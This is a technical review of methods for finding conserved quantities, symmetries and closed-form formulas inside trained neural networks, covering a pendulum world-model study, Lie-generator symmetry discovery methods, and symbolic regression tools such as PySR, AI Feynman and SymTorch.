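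F ≈ B∇C, with Bᵀ = −B

where B is a matrix of constants. Because B is antisymmetric, B∇C is always at right angles to ∇C, so motion in this direction keeps C constant. The same relation holds in mechanics between an energy function and the motion it produces.

For the oscillator, F = (v, −x). The energy E = ½(x² + v²) has the gradient (x, v), and the matrix B with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns this into (v, −x), which equals F on every orbit. The gradient of E² is 2E(x, v), which the same matrix turns into 2E(v, −x). This has the correct direction, but its speed is multiplied by 2E, which is 1 on the smaller orbit and 2 on the larger, so no single B can match both. The criterion does not determine the scale of the conserved quantity, because 2E fits as well as E if B is halved.

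The search for C is restricted to combinations of the eight most conserved candidates, and alternates between fitting the weights and fitting B. This leaves eight adjustable numbers instead of 1,819, which limits overfitting, although the candidates come from the same 52 videos.

In practice, flow alignment contributes less than the oscillator example suggests. The variance ratio alone gave an average energy correlation of 0.950, and the full procedure gave 0.973. Flow alignment mainly made the results more consistent, reducing the spread between the three models from 0.035 to 0.008. The gain in correlation may be small because a constant B may not exist in a network's coordinates, since a nonlinear change of coordinates generally makes B vary from state to state. The misfit of F ≈ B∇C grew from 0.738 to 0.876 as the number of directions rose from 6 to 12, even though the energy correlation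 improved, so Bao advises against reading the misfit as a measure of confidence.

### Untrained and damped models as controls

The search never uses the angle, the angular velocity or the energy. Bao compares the search's result with the textbook energy only afterwards, and the two had the correlations of about 0.97 mentioned earlier for the three trained models. The correlation could not be perfect, because the simulator's time steps make the textbook energy oscillate by about 12% even without friction.

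These correlations alone are weak evidence of learning, because the untrained models reached up to 0.91, and four of the six passed the 0.7 threshold that Bao had used in earlier experiments to indicate learning. Energy is essentially the pendulum's only conserved quantity, so the search will find something like it in any network that preserves the angle and velocity, even one with random weights. The agreement between the three trained models is better evidence of learning, and all three also scored higher than every untrained model.

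A second control used three models trained on videos of a damped pendulum, which has no continuous conserved quantity. Too much damping would make the test meaningless, because the pendulum would soon hang still and every quantity would look constant. Bao therefore chose the damping before training, at a level that left 34% of the original spread between trajectories late in the videos. In these models, the recovered quantity correlated with energy at only 0.018 to 0.090. On held-out data, the most conserved candidate had a variance ratio of at least 0.983, compared with at most 0.012 in the frictionless models.

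The damped models show that the search does not find a conserved quantity when the data have none. They are weaker evidence about the effect of training, because the videos changed along with the models, and the search would presumably also find nothing in an untrained network given videos of a damped pendulum. Bao also measures conservation while the model receives each real frame. A hidden state that tracks the pendulum in the video will then contain a constant energy, whether or not the model would conserve energy when predicting on its own.

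### Correcting the drift

When the model predicts on its own, the recovered quantity starts to drift. *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (2026) explains how this can happen in any model that repeatedly takes its own output as input. An error in a conserved quantity that is negligible in one step can accumulate over many, and training on one-step accuracy does little to prevent this.

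If the drift contributes to bad predictions, then removing it should improve them. After every predicted step, Bao moves the state back towards the level set on which it started:

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C / |∇C|²

C₀ is the value of C at the start, and α sets the strength of the correction. For the oscillator with C = x² + v² and C₀ = 1, if an error moves the state from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), C becomes 1.21 and ∇C becomes (2.2, 0). A full correction, with α = 1, subtracts 0.21 × 2.2/4.84, or about 0.095, from x and brings it back to 1.005. Bao used values of α up to 0.4, the largest of which removes a little under half of the drift at each step.

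The technique has long been used in numerical analysis to stop rounding and step-size errors from changing a known energy. *FINDE* (Matsubara and Yaguchi, 2022) extended it to unknown quantities. It trains a network to learn them together with a model of the motion, then removes the part of the predicted velocity that would change them. Chen and colleagues used a related correction in their video model, occasionally passing a prediction through the neural state variables. This pulled the prediction back towards the surface of possible states and kept the frames from blurring. Bao's experiment is new in applying the correction to a model that was not trained with it, so the effect is evidence about the model as it already was.

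At the strongest setting, the correction reduced the pixel error over 50 predicted steps by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. For comparison, Bao enforced 20 random polynomials in each model, with weights of the same overall size. The median trial increased the error by 53.9%, and only seven of the 60 reduced it. Applying the correction to the damped models, using the quantities recovered from them, increased the error by 0.5%.

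All seven of the random constraints that helped were in the third model. In that model, three of the 20 random constraints did better than the recovered quantity across the range of strengths, and the best reduced the error by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for the recovered quantity. Bao has no explanation for this. Since random constraints also helped, the improvement in that model can't be attributed to the energy in particular.

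Random polynomials are a weak baseline even in the other two models. Most of them change during the true motion, so holding one at its initial value pushes the state away from where the pendulum should be. Their corrections are also likely to be larger, even with equally large weights, because C(z) − C₀ stays small only for a nearly conserved quantity. Random corrections scaled to the same size as the real ones would be a harder test. Bao also fitted C and measured the improvement on the same 52 videos, so the gain on new videos could be smaller.

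The accumulated energy drift explained at most about 19% of the variation in how badly the model's predictions went wrong. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained DreamerV3 and two other world models on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm, and found broader problems. They compared the hidden state that a model predicts several steps ahead with the one it reaches after seeing the real frames. For DreamerV3 on the cart, the agreement after ten steps (measured by R², where 100% is perfect) was 95% when the model received exact positions and velocities, but 64% when it received only pixels. Velocities were also harder to read from the hidden states than positions, especially in models trained on pixels. This matters for a search like Bao's because kinetic energy depends on the square of the velocity.

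Bao's study covers three trained models, all with the same architecture and trained on one system, a pendulum. The pendulum is an unusually favourable case because it has only one conserved quantity to find. An orbiting planet conserves both energy and angular momentum, so the most conserved candidates could be mixtures of the two and their products. Flow alignment might pick out the energy from such a mixture, but the pendulum experiments could not test this. Bao also left out collisions, interacting objects and outside forces. A motor pushing the pendulum, for example, would change its energy, so there would be no constant energy to find.

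## Reading symmetries off a trained network

Researchers find conserved quantities by fixing a velocity f and solving ∇H · f = 0 for the function H. They can use the same equation to find a trained network's continuous symmetries by setting H to the network and solving for f, which is now an infinitesimal change to the network's input. They do not need to guess the symmetries first.

### A linear condition on the generator

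Let f now be the function that a network computes, x its input (a list of n numbers) and A an n × n matrix. The matrices exp(tA), one for each number t, form a continuous family of transformations. If none of them changes the output, then f(exp(tA)x) = f(x) for every t, so the left-hand side has zero derivative with respect to t. At t = 0, the chain rule gives

∇f(x) · Ax = 0

Here Ax is the direction in which the input starts to move. Conversely, if the condition holds at every x, the output stays constant as the input moves, because the condition also holds at exp(tA)x, the input's position at time t.

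This condition is linear in the entries of A, however complicated the network is, so each data point gives one linear equation in n² unknowns. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) computes the gradients by automatic differentiation and stacks the equations into a matrix with one row per data point. It then applies a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the space of unknowns and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one, called its singular value. A direction with a singular value of zero solves every equation, and its n² entries, arranged as an n × n matrix, form a generator.

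For f = x² + y², the gradient is (2x, 2y). If A has the rows (a₁₁, a₁₂) and (a₂₁, a₂₂), the condition, divided by 2, is

a₁₁x² + (a₁₂ + a₂₁)xy + a₂₂y² = 0

Three data points are enough to solve it:

- At (1, 0), it gives a₁₁ = 0.
- At (0, 1), it gives a₂₂ = 0.
- At (1, 1), it gives a₁₁ + a₁₂ + a₂₁ + a₂₂ = 0, so a₁₂ = −a₂₁.

The only solutions are multiples of the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which generates rotations. Without the third point, a₁₂ and a₂₁ could take any values, and the calculation would wrongly count a shear as a symmetry.

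Moskalev and colleagues first tested LieGG on a network whose ten inputs form two five-dimensional vectors. They trained it on a formula that depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, so rotating both vectors together doesn't change the formula's value. Rotations in five dimensions have ten generators, and LieGG recovered them from a network with no built-in symmetry. Using 0.25% of the training samples worked as well as using all of them.

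Each result gets two scores. The symmetry variance is the square of the smallest singular value divided by the number of data points, and measures how much the output still changes under the network's best symmetry. The symmetry bias is the distance between the recovered matrix and the nearest true generator. A network can do well on one and badly on the other, for example if it is almost perfectly invariant under a slightly wrong transformation.

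An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so A would have 614,656 entries. For images, Moskalev and colleagues therefore consider only 2 × 2 matrices that act on the pixel coordinates, which leaves four unknowns. These matrices can represent rotation, scaling and shearing about the centre, but not translation. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, LieGG recovered rotation from both a two-layer and a six-layer network. The rotation recovered from the two-layer network included some scaling and shearing, and neither network was fully invariant. Across networks of different sizes, accuracy correlated at −0.49 with the symmetry variance and −0.31 with the bias. More accurate networks therefore tended to be more symmetric, but equally accurate networks could differ considerably in symmetry.

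### When the output should change too

Rotating the present positions of two orbiting bodies should rotate their predicted positions, not leave them unchanged. For this kind of symmetry, called equivariance, the requirement is f(exp(tA)x) = exp(tB)f(x), where B generates the matching change in the output. Differentiating at t = 0 gives

∇f(x)Ax = Bf(x)

where ∇f(x) is now the matrix of derivatives of every output. Hu, Li and Lin (2024), in *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types*, solve this equation for A and B together. Their method, LieSD, is otherwise much like LieGG, and setting B = 0 recovers the condition for invariance.

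If A and B are unrestricted, the equation can have far too many solutions. When f is an invertible linear map, f(x) = Mx, B = MAM⁻¹ solves the equation for any A. A harmonic oscillator's next state is a linear function of its present one, so every linear transformation would count as a symmetry. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict the matrices according to what the inputs and outputs represent. In the two-body problem, they use separate 2 × 2 matrices for the position and momentum of each body. LieSD then found one singular value near zero, and the corresponding generator rotated all four vectors together.

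The restriction mattered even more for a network that predicts a rigid body's inertia matrix, a 3 × 3 table describing its resistance to rotation. When LieSD treated the output as a matrix, it found three rotations, a uniform scaling and a trivial solution that changes nothing. When it treated the output as a plain list of nine numbers, it found 26 near-zero singular values, and their generators were largely meaningless. This is probably partly because an inertia matrix is symmetric, so three of the nine numbers are duplicates, and adding the difference between two duplicates to any entry adds zero.

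The difference between the two sides, ∇f(x)Ax − Bf(x), is the Lie derivative of f, up to a choice of sign. It is linear in both f and the generator, and Otto and colleagues build their framework on this property. One can therefore also enforce known symmetries by fixing the generators and solving for f, for example by constraining a network's weights. The framework can also promote symmetry during training by adding a penalty equal to the sum of the singular values. This pushes some of them to zero, so the model breaks a candidate symmetry only if doing so improves its fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty.

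### How symmetric image models are

If the generator is known, the size of the Lie derivative measures how badly a network violates the symmetry. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) averaged the derivative's squared length over images and divided by the number of outputs. They applied this measure to 410 image classifiers for translation, rotation and shearing.

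Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in an image, which is meant to make them equivariant under translation. However, at a given accuracy they were no more equivariant than vision transformers, which lack this design. More accurate models had smaller equivariance errors, whatever their architecture. Using larger models, more data and better training reduced these errors more than adding a filter designed to reduce them.

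The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so Gruver and colleagues could split a network's total error into contributions from its layers. They attribute most of it to aliasing. A pixel grid cannot represent very fine patterns, so they show up as coarser ones, which move by the wrong amount when the image shifts. A test that shifts images only by whole numbers of pixels would miss this problem.

### Learning the transformation by training

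*Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Walters and colleagues, 2023) introduces LieGAN, which looks for symmetries in a dataset without needing a network trained on the task. LieGAN learns a few matrices L₁, L₂, …. At each training step, it draws random coefficients w₁, w₂, … and applies exp(w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …) to the training examples, including their outputs if the task is equivariant. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the transformed examples from the originals. The matrices are adjusted to make this harder, which favours transformations that leave the distribution of the data unchanged. The identity transformation also leaves it unchanged, so the loss penalises similarity between transformed examples and their originals. It also penalises similarity between the matrices.

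On simulated pairs of orbiting bodies, LieGAN learned a generator with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the true rotation. It also recovered rotation by a seventh of a turn from a function with only that discrete symmetry, with a mean absolute error of 0.003. On data for recognising particle jets produced by top quarks, it found approximations to the six generators of the Lorentz group, which consists of rotations and changes between observers in relative motion. The quadratic form that these generators preserve had a cosine similarity of −0.9975 to the spacetime interval, where the sign is only a convention.

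LieGAN is guaranteed to be able to match the original distribution with the full rotation group only if the data are spread evenly along each path that a rotation traces out. Hu and colleagues point out that face recognition data don't meet this condition, since most photographs show faces from the front. They compared LieGAN with LieSD by measuring how far the space spanned by the recovered generators is from the space spanned by the true ones. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score is 2 for the two-body problem, which has one true generator, and 14 for seven generators.

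| Task | LieSD | LieGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Two bodies, evenly spread data | 0.0265 | 0.000333 |
| Two bodies, unevenly spread data | 0.0717 | 0.935 |
| Top-quark jets, LieGAN set to 7 generators | 0.00147 | 2.49 |
| Top-quark jets, LieGAN set to 9 generators | 0.00147 | 2.22 |

LieGAN was more accurate than LieSD on the evenly spread data but failed on the uneven data, where LieSD still worked. Hu and colleagues say that choosing nine generators made LieGAN worse on the jets, although its average error in the table was slightly lower. The generators did overlap more, and the output didn't show which two were extra.

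LieGAN also had trouble with digits rotated by at most 45° in either direction. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) reports that LieGAN got the range of rotations wrong and found a wide range of horizontal shifts that the data did not contain. The competing model in that comparison had an easier task because, according to *LieAugmenter* (2025), it learns how far each of a pre-specified set of transformations applies.

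Forestano, Matchev and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Symmetries and Their Lie Groups, Algebras, and Subalgebras*, also learn generators by training, but they start from a function φ, as LieGG does. Their program adjusts a generator G to minimise the average of

[φ(x + εG(x)) − φ(x)]² / ε²

for a small ε. Further terms keep G from shrinking to zero and make several generators differ from one another. The last term requires closure: for any two generators G and G′, the combination GG′ − G′G must be a weighted sum of the generators in the set. Without closure, the set would not generate a group of its own.

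The user has to choose the number of generators and see whether training succeeds. When φ was the length of a three-dimensional vector, training succeeded with one or three generators but not with two or four. This is correct, because rotations in three dimensions have three generators and rotations about a single axis have one. The program also recovered the six generators of the Lorentz group and the 45 generators of rotations in ten dimensions. In the experiments with up to five dimensions, training stopped once the loss reached 10⁻¹². But Forestano and colleagues used exact, noise-free formulas for φ, so these results do not show how well the method would work on a trained network with errors.

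### Deciding which singular values count as zero

The singular values of a real network are never exactly zero, so LieGG and LieSD both need a cutoff. Hu and colleagues look for values much closer to zero than the rest. This works well when the gap is clear, as in the jet experiment, where seven of the sixteen values were close to zero. The networks trained on rotated digits had a less distinct set of small values.

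A small singular value can also have causes other than a symmetry. A classifier that is almost certain of its answer may have a tiny gradient in every direction, which makes all its singular values small, so their absolute size is a poor guide. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *LieDiscover* that a finite sample can create false solutions, as the two-point version of the example above did. Their program uses gaps between the singular values to propose several cutoffs, then chooses among them by checking how stable the solutions are and how well they satisfy the equations.

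More data from the same source will not remove every false solution. If the second input is zero in every example, a₁₂ and a₂₂ are multiplied by zero in every equation and can take any value. A pixel that is always black has this effect in images, and it similarly adds a false conserved quantity in AI Poincaré.

Even a true solution may hold only near the data. Training only on upright digits does little to constrain how a network's output changes as a digit tilts, so its gradient in that direction may be almost arbitrary. The condition must also hold all the way through a large rotation before one can conclude that the rotation leaves the output unchanged. Gruver and colleagues found that image models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and still less so on medical images unlike their training data.

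### Nonlinear and discrete symmetries

A matrix can generate only linear transformations, and some simple functions have no linear symmetries of this kind. The pendulum's energy, E = ½ω² − g cos θ, has the gradient (g sin θ, ω), so the condition for a matrix generator is

g sin θ (a₁₁θ + a₁₂ω) + ω(a₂₁θ + a₂₂ω) = 0

All four entries must be zero for this to hold at every θ and ω, so LieGG would find no symmetry in a network that computed the energy perfectly. But the energy does have a continuous symmetry. The pendulum's own motion moves each state in the direction (ω, −g sin θ) and keeps E constant. If the data contain only small swings, sin θ is close to θ, and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−g, 0) is almost a solution. LieGG would then return a small singular value for a symmetry that fails at larger angles.

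One remedy is to find coordinates in which the symmetry becomes linear. In *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery*, Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues (2023) introduce LaLiGAN, which adds an encoder and a decoder to LieGAN. The encoder maps the data to a latent space, a matrix transforms them there, and the decoder maps them back. For the pendulum, an encoder could turn the closed loops of constant energy into circles, on which the symmetry is a rotation. Yang and colleagues prove that this design can approximate nonlinear symmetries under certain conditions, one of which is that no transformation except the identity leaves any point fixed. This condition excludes the pendulum's resting point.

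The extra freedom also creates two new problems. If the encoder maps the data onto a line, a matrix that leaves the line unchanged but alters the rest of the latent space can be mistaken for a symmetry. If the latent data form a circle that is not centred on the origin, no matrix can rotate them around the circle. Yang and colleagues address the first problem by constraining the encoder's last layer and the second by centring each batch of data.

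Another remedy is to replace Ax with a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as θ, ω and sin θ. The equations remain linear in the weights, so the same calculation works, but it can find only symmetries that the chosen functions can express. LieDiscover starts with a few simple functions and uses reinforcement learning to add others that reveal further symmetries. On eight partial differential equations, it recovered generators containing higher powers, exponentials and trigonometric functions. LieDiscover first fits an equation to the data, so it finds symmetries of that equation, not of a neural network. The method of Forestano and colleagues can instead use a neural network as the generator. This is more flexible and worked even for functions with jumps or corners, but it does not produce a formula.

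No generator can represent a transformation that has no infinitesimal version, such as the pendulum's left-right reflection. LieGAN can find a rotation by a seventh of a turn, because that is one step along a continuous rotation, but not a reflection. Otto and colleagues show that checking for a group that contains both rotations and reflections takes two kinds of test. The first uses the Lie derivative to test for the rotations. The second covers the rest by comparing the outputs before and after a single reflection, which someone has to propose first. AI Feynman, a program that searches for formulas, similarly tests a trained network for a short list of symmetries chosen in advance.

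Language models raise a related difficulty because their inputs are discrete tokens, which cannot be changed by an infinitesimal amount. One could apply the condition to a model's internal activations instead, but with 4,096 activations, A would have about 17 million entries. The search would then need strong restrictions, and activations have no obvious equivalent of the pixel coordinates that supply those restrictions for images. None of the experiments described here applied the condition to activations.

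### Symmetries of the data, the task and the network

These methods find different kinds of symmetry. LieGAN finds transformations that leave the data distribution unchanged, while LieGG and LieSD find transformations that a particular network respects. A researcher may instead want the symmetries of the ideal task, meaning the function that a perfect network would compute.

A dataset can have symmetries that the task lacks. In the two-body data, the bodies have equal masses and the origin is at their centre of mass, so their positions are always exactly opposite. When Yang and colleagues let LieGAN combine the coordinates of different bodies, it found a generator that mixes them. They regard this as another way of writing the same rotation. Hu and colleagues object that the generator has no physical meaning, because it depends on the equal masses and the choice of origin. It would not apply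 to a planet and its moon, which have unequal masses.

The task can also have symmetries that the data lack. For example, a person's identity doesn't depend on the viewing angle, but a dataset may show faces mostly from the front. A symmetry may hold only over a limited range. Tilting a 6 slightly leaves it a 6, but turning it upside down makes it a 9. Both rotations have the same generator, so finding the generator does not show where the symmetry stops.

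Hu and colleagues use the trained network as a stand-in for the task, which is reasonable only if the network has learned the task accurately, including its gradients. Someone studying the network itself can use the same calculation without that assumption, because a symmetry that the network has but the task lacks is still a finding about the network. The jet experiment may contain such a symmetry. The seventh generator that LieSD found multiplies every energy and momentum by the same factor, and Hu and colleagues list this scaling as a symmetry of the task. But the top quark has a fixed mass, so a jet's mass is useful evidence of whether a top quark produced it, and doubling all the energies and momenta in a jet doubles that mass. An ideal classifier should therefore be sensitive to this scaling, even if the trained network was not.

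## Turning a learned quantity into a formula

A search for conserved quantities or symmetries often produces another neural network. Its output may stay constant along every trajectory, but nobody can read a law of physics from its weights. Symbolic regression can turn such a network into a formula by searching for a short mathematical expression that fits a table of inputs and outputs. The table can contain measurements or numbers recorded from any part of a trained network.

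### Searching over expressions

Most programs store a candidate formula as a tree. For the pendulum's energy, 0.5·ω·ω − 9.8·cos θ, the top node is the minus sign, and the kinetic and potential terms form the two branches below it. The tree has ten nodes, one for each operator, variable and constant.

The number of possible trees grows exponentially with their size, so a program can try them all only if the formula is very short. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that searches by imitating natural selection instead. By default, it starts with 40 populations of 1,000 small random expressions. It repeatedly draws a few expressions from a population and usually selects the fittest. It then copies the selected expression and either changes part of the copy (mutation), for example by turning cos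 into sin, or swaps branches between two expressions (crossover). The new expression replaces the oldest member of the population rather than the worst, so that one early success doesn't take over.

Random changes are a slow way to adjust a constant from 9.7 to 9.8. PySR therefore periodically fits the constants in its expressions with BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the slope of the error. It also simplifies the expressions then, but not after every mutation, because a useless expression can lead to a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x is always zero, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y.

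A longer formula can usually fit the data better, so PySR returns the most accurate expression it has found at each level of complexity, which by default is the number of nodes. Together these expressions form a trade-off curve called the Pareto front. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, show such a curve for data on how kinetic energy depends on mass, speed and the speed of light. It contains four formulas, including the classical mv²/2 and Einstein's more complex and more accurate one. To choose a single formula, PySR gives each one a score:

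score = log(error of the next simpler formula / error of this formula) / (added complexity)

The highest score goes to the formula where a little extra complexity reduces the error most.

### Splitting the problem with a neural network

A genetic search can get stuck on a formula that is fairly accurate but has the wrong structure. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, point out that the parts of a correct formula may also fit badly on their own. For example, the numerator of a fraction may be useless without its denominator, so the search discards it before the two can be combined. Their program therefore tries to break a problem into smaller ones before searching for formulas.

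Checking whether f(x₁, x₂) depends only on the difference between x₁ and x₂ requires comparing f(x₁, x₂) with f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a), but the data table is unlikely to include both points. AI Feynman trains a neural network on the table and uses its predictions for the missing points. If the two outputs agree to within seven times the network's error on held-out data, the program replaces the two variables with their difference and starts again with one fewer variable. It also tests whether their sum, product or ratio can replace them.

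Another test checks for separability, meaning that f is a product g(x₁)h(x₂) or a sum of two such parts. For a product, the program picks constants c₁ and c₂ and checks whether

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

If f is the product g(c₁)h(c₂), the factors cancel and the equation holds. The program can then search for g and h separately.

Newton's law of gravitation shows how these steps combine. The force depends on nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Requiring the units to match reduces these to six dimensionless variables. The program then uses the network to find two translation symmetries, which leaves four variables. It also finds that the ratio of the masses can be separated from the other three. A polynomial fits one of the two resulting parts directly and the other after the program takes its reciprocal.

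AI Feynman found all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Eureqa, a commercial program based on Schmidt and Lipson's genetic search, found 71. Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned their program on these equations, so a fairer comparison is a set of 20 harder ones that they analysed only afterwards. AI Feynman found 18 of those and Eureqa found three. On a third set, the gap was smaller, with AI Feynman finding 66.7% and Eureqa 48.9%. Udrescu and Tegmark explain that most equations in this set are arbitrary combinations of functions, without the symmetries and separability that AI Feynman uses.

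*Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) lists reliance on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinates, among the remaining limits of automated symbolic regression. A planet's orbit, for example, has a much shorter formula in distance and angle from the sun than in positions measured from the moving Earth.

### Hidden units with an unknown scale

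AI Feynman's network is trained to reproduce an output that is already in the data, but a hidden unit has no such target. A Siamese network trained to recognise whether two observations share an invariant can use almost any function of that invariant. If the invariant is g(x), the hidden unit computes φ(g(x)), where φ is whatever distortion training produced. Ordinary symbolic regression on the unit's values therefore has to describe φ as well as g. Even when g has a short formula, φ is usually an irregular curve without one, so the search returns a long formula or fails.

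Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, remove φ by comparing gradients instead of values. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(x) = φ(g(x)) is

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x)

At each point, φ′ is a single number, so it changes the gradient's length but not the line it lies along. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the effect of φ, except that the gradient points the opposite way if φ is decreasing.

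Suppose a hidden unit in a network trained on a harmonic oscillator computes f = exp(3(x² + v²)), and the search is testing the candidate g = x² + v². At x = 0.6 and v = 0.8, f is about 20.1 and g is 1, so comparing values would reject g. The gradients there are about (72.3, 96.4) for f and (1.2, 1.6) for g, but both become (0.6, 0.8) when divided by their lengths. The normalized gradients also match at every other point except the origin, where both gradients are zero. A wrong candidate such as x² + 2v² gives about (0.35, 0.94) at the same point, which doesn't match. The search can therefore find x² + v² without working out the exponential. Ordinary regression might also have worked in this example because φ has a simple formula, but a trained network's φ rarely does.

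The program computes the hidden unit's gradient with respect to the network's inputs at many data points. A modified version of PySR then looks for expressions whose normalised gradients are closest to these. Udrescu and colleagues had earlier used the same chain-rule argument to simplify formulas, ignoring the sign of the gradient. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) applied the argument to classifiers.

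Like a test of conservation, gradient matching can't distinguish E from exp(E), so the choice between them has to rest on the preference for short formulas. If φ matters too, one can then fit the unit's value as a function of g, which is a one-variable problem.

Wetzel gives a proof that if two functions have matching normalised gradients throughout a region without holes, each is a function of the other. The proof assumes that φ′ is the same at all points with the same value of g, which can fail when a level set has separate pieces. For example, a pendulum turning over the top clockwise can have the same energy E as one turning anticlockwise, but no trajectory connects the two motions. A network could output E for swings and anticlockwise turns and a steeper function of E for clockwise turns. Its normalised gradients would still match those of E everywhere, so the search would return the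 energy without showing that the unit also encodes the direction of turning. The training objective of a Siamese network even favours such a function, because it helps to tell trajectories apart.

### Twelve invariants with known answers

Patel and Wetzel tested the method on 12 Siamese networks, each of which compressed its input to a single number.

| Data | Invariants recovered |
|---|---|
| Matrices under a change of basis | Trace (2×2, 3×3 and 4×4), determinant (2×2), sum of principal minors (3×3 antisymmetric) |
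| Electric and magnetic fields seen by moving observers | Inner product of the two fields |
| A particle moving in one dimension, in four different potentials | Energy (four experiments) |
| A particle moving in a plane around a centre of attraction | Angular momentum |
| Events seen by moving observers | Spacetime interval |

In every experiment, the search found a formula equivalent to the correct one, apart from small errors in the constants. For a particle with potential energy ½x² + ¼x⁴, it returned v² + x² + 0.513x⁴. This is twice the energy, except that the last constant should be 0.5.

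Finding the determinant took an extra step. A change of basis turns a matrix A into MAM⁻¹, which has the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same determinant. Either would identify matching matrices, and the network learned the trace. Patel and Wetzel then trained it on examples in which the matching and non-matching matrices all had the same trace. The network had to learn something else, and the search returned A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂, the determinant with its sign reversed. The same technique, which had earlier found the energy of an orbit, requires a formula for the first invariant.

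The 12 successes out of 12 are weaker evidence of discovery than they seem, because Patel and Wetzel chose the formula on each Pareto front that came closest to the known answer. They note that this formula was often at the steepest drop in error, but choosing by that rule could still give the wrong formula when the answer is unknown. In some cases the network had learned only a polynomial approximation, which they corrected by sampling the data over a wider range. A researcher studying an unknown system might have accepted the approximation. The experiments do show that the right formula was among a short list of candidates.

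The networks also received convenient inputs, such as positions and velocities. The hidden states of Bao's world model depend on thousands of pixel values, and the pendulum's energy has no short formula in terms of those pixels. Gradient matching would first need variables in which the energy has a short formula.

### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) makes large problems easier by fitting formulas to separate parts of a network. It uses graph networks, which represent objects as nodes and interactions as links. For a set of particles, one small network takes the properties of two particles and returns a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second small network converts the sum into the particle's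 acceleration.

Suppose each of the two small networks has N candidate formulas. A direct search for the overall formula would have to consider every pair, or N² combinations. After training the graph network, one can record the inputs and outputs of each small network and fit a formula to each separately, which means considering only 2N candidates. With N = 10⁹, this reduces the search from 10¹⁸ combinations to 2 × 10⁹ candidates.

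The messages can correspond to forces because forces add. If we ignore mass, applying the second network to a sum of messages must give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the outputs, so the network must be linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as the force, this linear function can be inverted, so each message is a linear transformation of the force. If a message has more components than the force, the network can spread the same information across them in many ways.

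Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated particles. For springs in two dimensions, the true force explained only 3% of the variance in the main message components when each message had 100 unrestricted components. A penalty on the size of the messages, which pushed most components towards zero, raised this to almost 100%. For electric charges, the same penalty failed (0.4%), but limiting the messages to two components worked (95%). One formula recovered for the springs was approximately

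(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis and r is the total distance. This is the force of a spring with rest length 1, measured along a direction that the network happened to choose.

They also used the method to predict the density of a clump of dark matter from its neighbours, a problem with no known formula. The resulting formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed one. In another test, they left out the densest 20% of the clumps during training. The graph network's error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the clumps it had not seen, while the formula's errors were 0.081 and 0.089. The formula therefore generalised better than the network it came from. This is an advantage for a cosmologist, but it also means the formula did not describe what the network computed outside its training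 data.

### SymTorch

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) extends this approach to any component of a network built with the PyTorch software library. SymTorch records the component's inputs and outputs and uses PySR to fit a formula to each output. It can also replace the component with these formulas, so that the rest of the network can continue training.

Tan and colleagues repeated the force-law experiments with four kinds of force and two message components for each. SymTorch found the correct form for all eight components, whether they limited the messages to two numbers from the start or gradually reduced them to two during training. With 100 unrestricted components, it found only four of the eight. Yet the unrestricted networks predicted about as well, with an average error of 18.2 for electric charges, compared with 19.1 for networks limited to two components. Accurate predictions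 therefore don't guarantee that one part of a network computes something with a readable formula. Tan and colleagues contrast their results with those from transformers trained on planetary motion, for which symbolic regression returned inconsistent force laws.

One of these searches shows how PySR's score works. For a force proportional to 1/r², the error was 0.0260 at complexity 16, 0.0128 at complexity 18 and 0.0125 at complexity 20. Going from 16 to 18 halved the error and going to 20 hardly changed it, so PySR chose the formula at complexity 18, which had the correct form.

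Two of the recovered laws lacked the mass of the particle on which the force acts. Tan and colleagues explain that the first small network can compute either forces or accelerations, because either network can divide by the mass without changing the predictions. Both formulas correctly described what the first network computed, which was the acceleration rather than the force. The researchers also gave the search Δx, Δy and r as variables, so it didn't have to derive the fact that only relative positions matter.

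Another experiment used the chaotic Lorenz system. Its state has three variables, which Tan and colleagues mixed at random into ten observed ones. They trained a network to compress the ten numbers to three latent variables, predict how fast these change, and convert the result back. The training doesn't require the latent variables to match the original three, so the network can learn any linear mixture of the originals. SymTorch's formulas for the latent variables looked little like the Lorenz equations, but after conversion to the original coordinates, their trajectories traced the system's characteristic two lobes.

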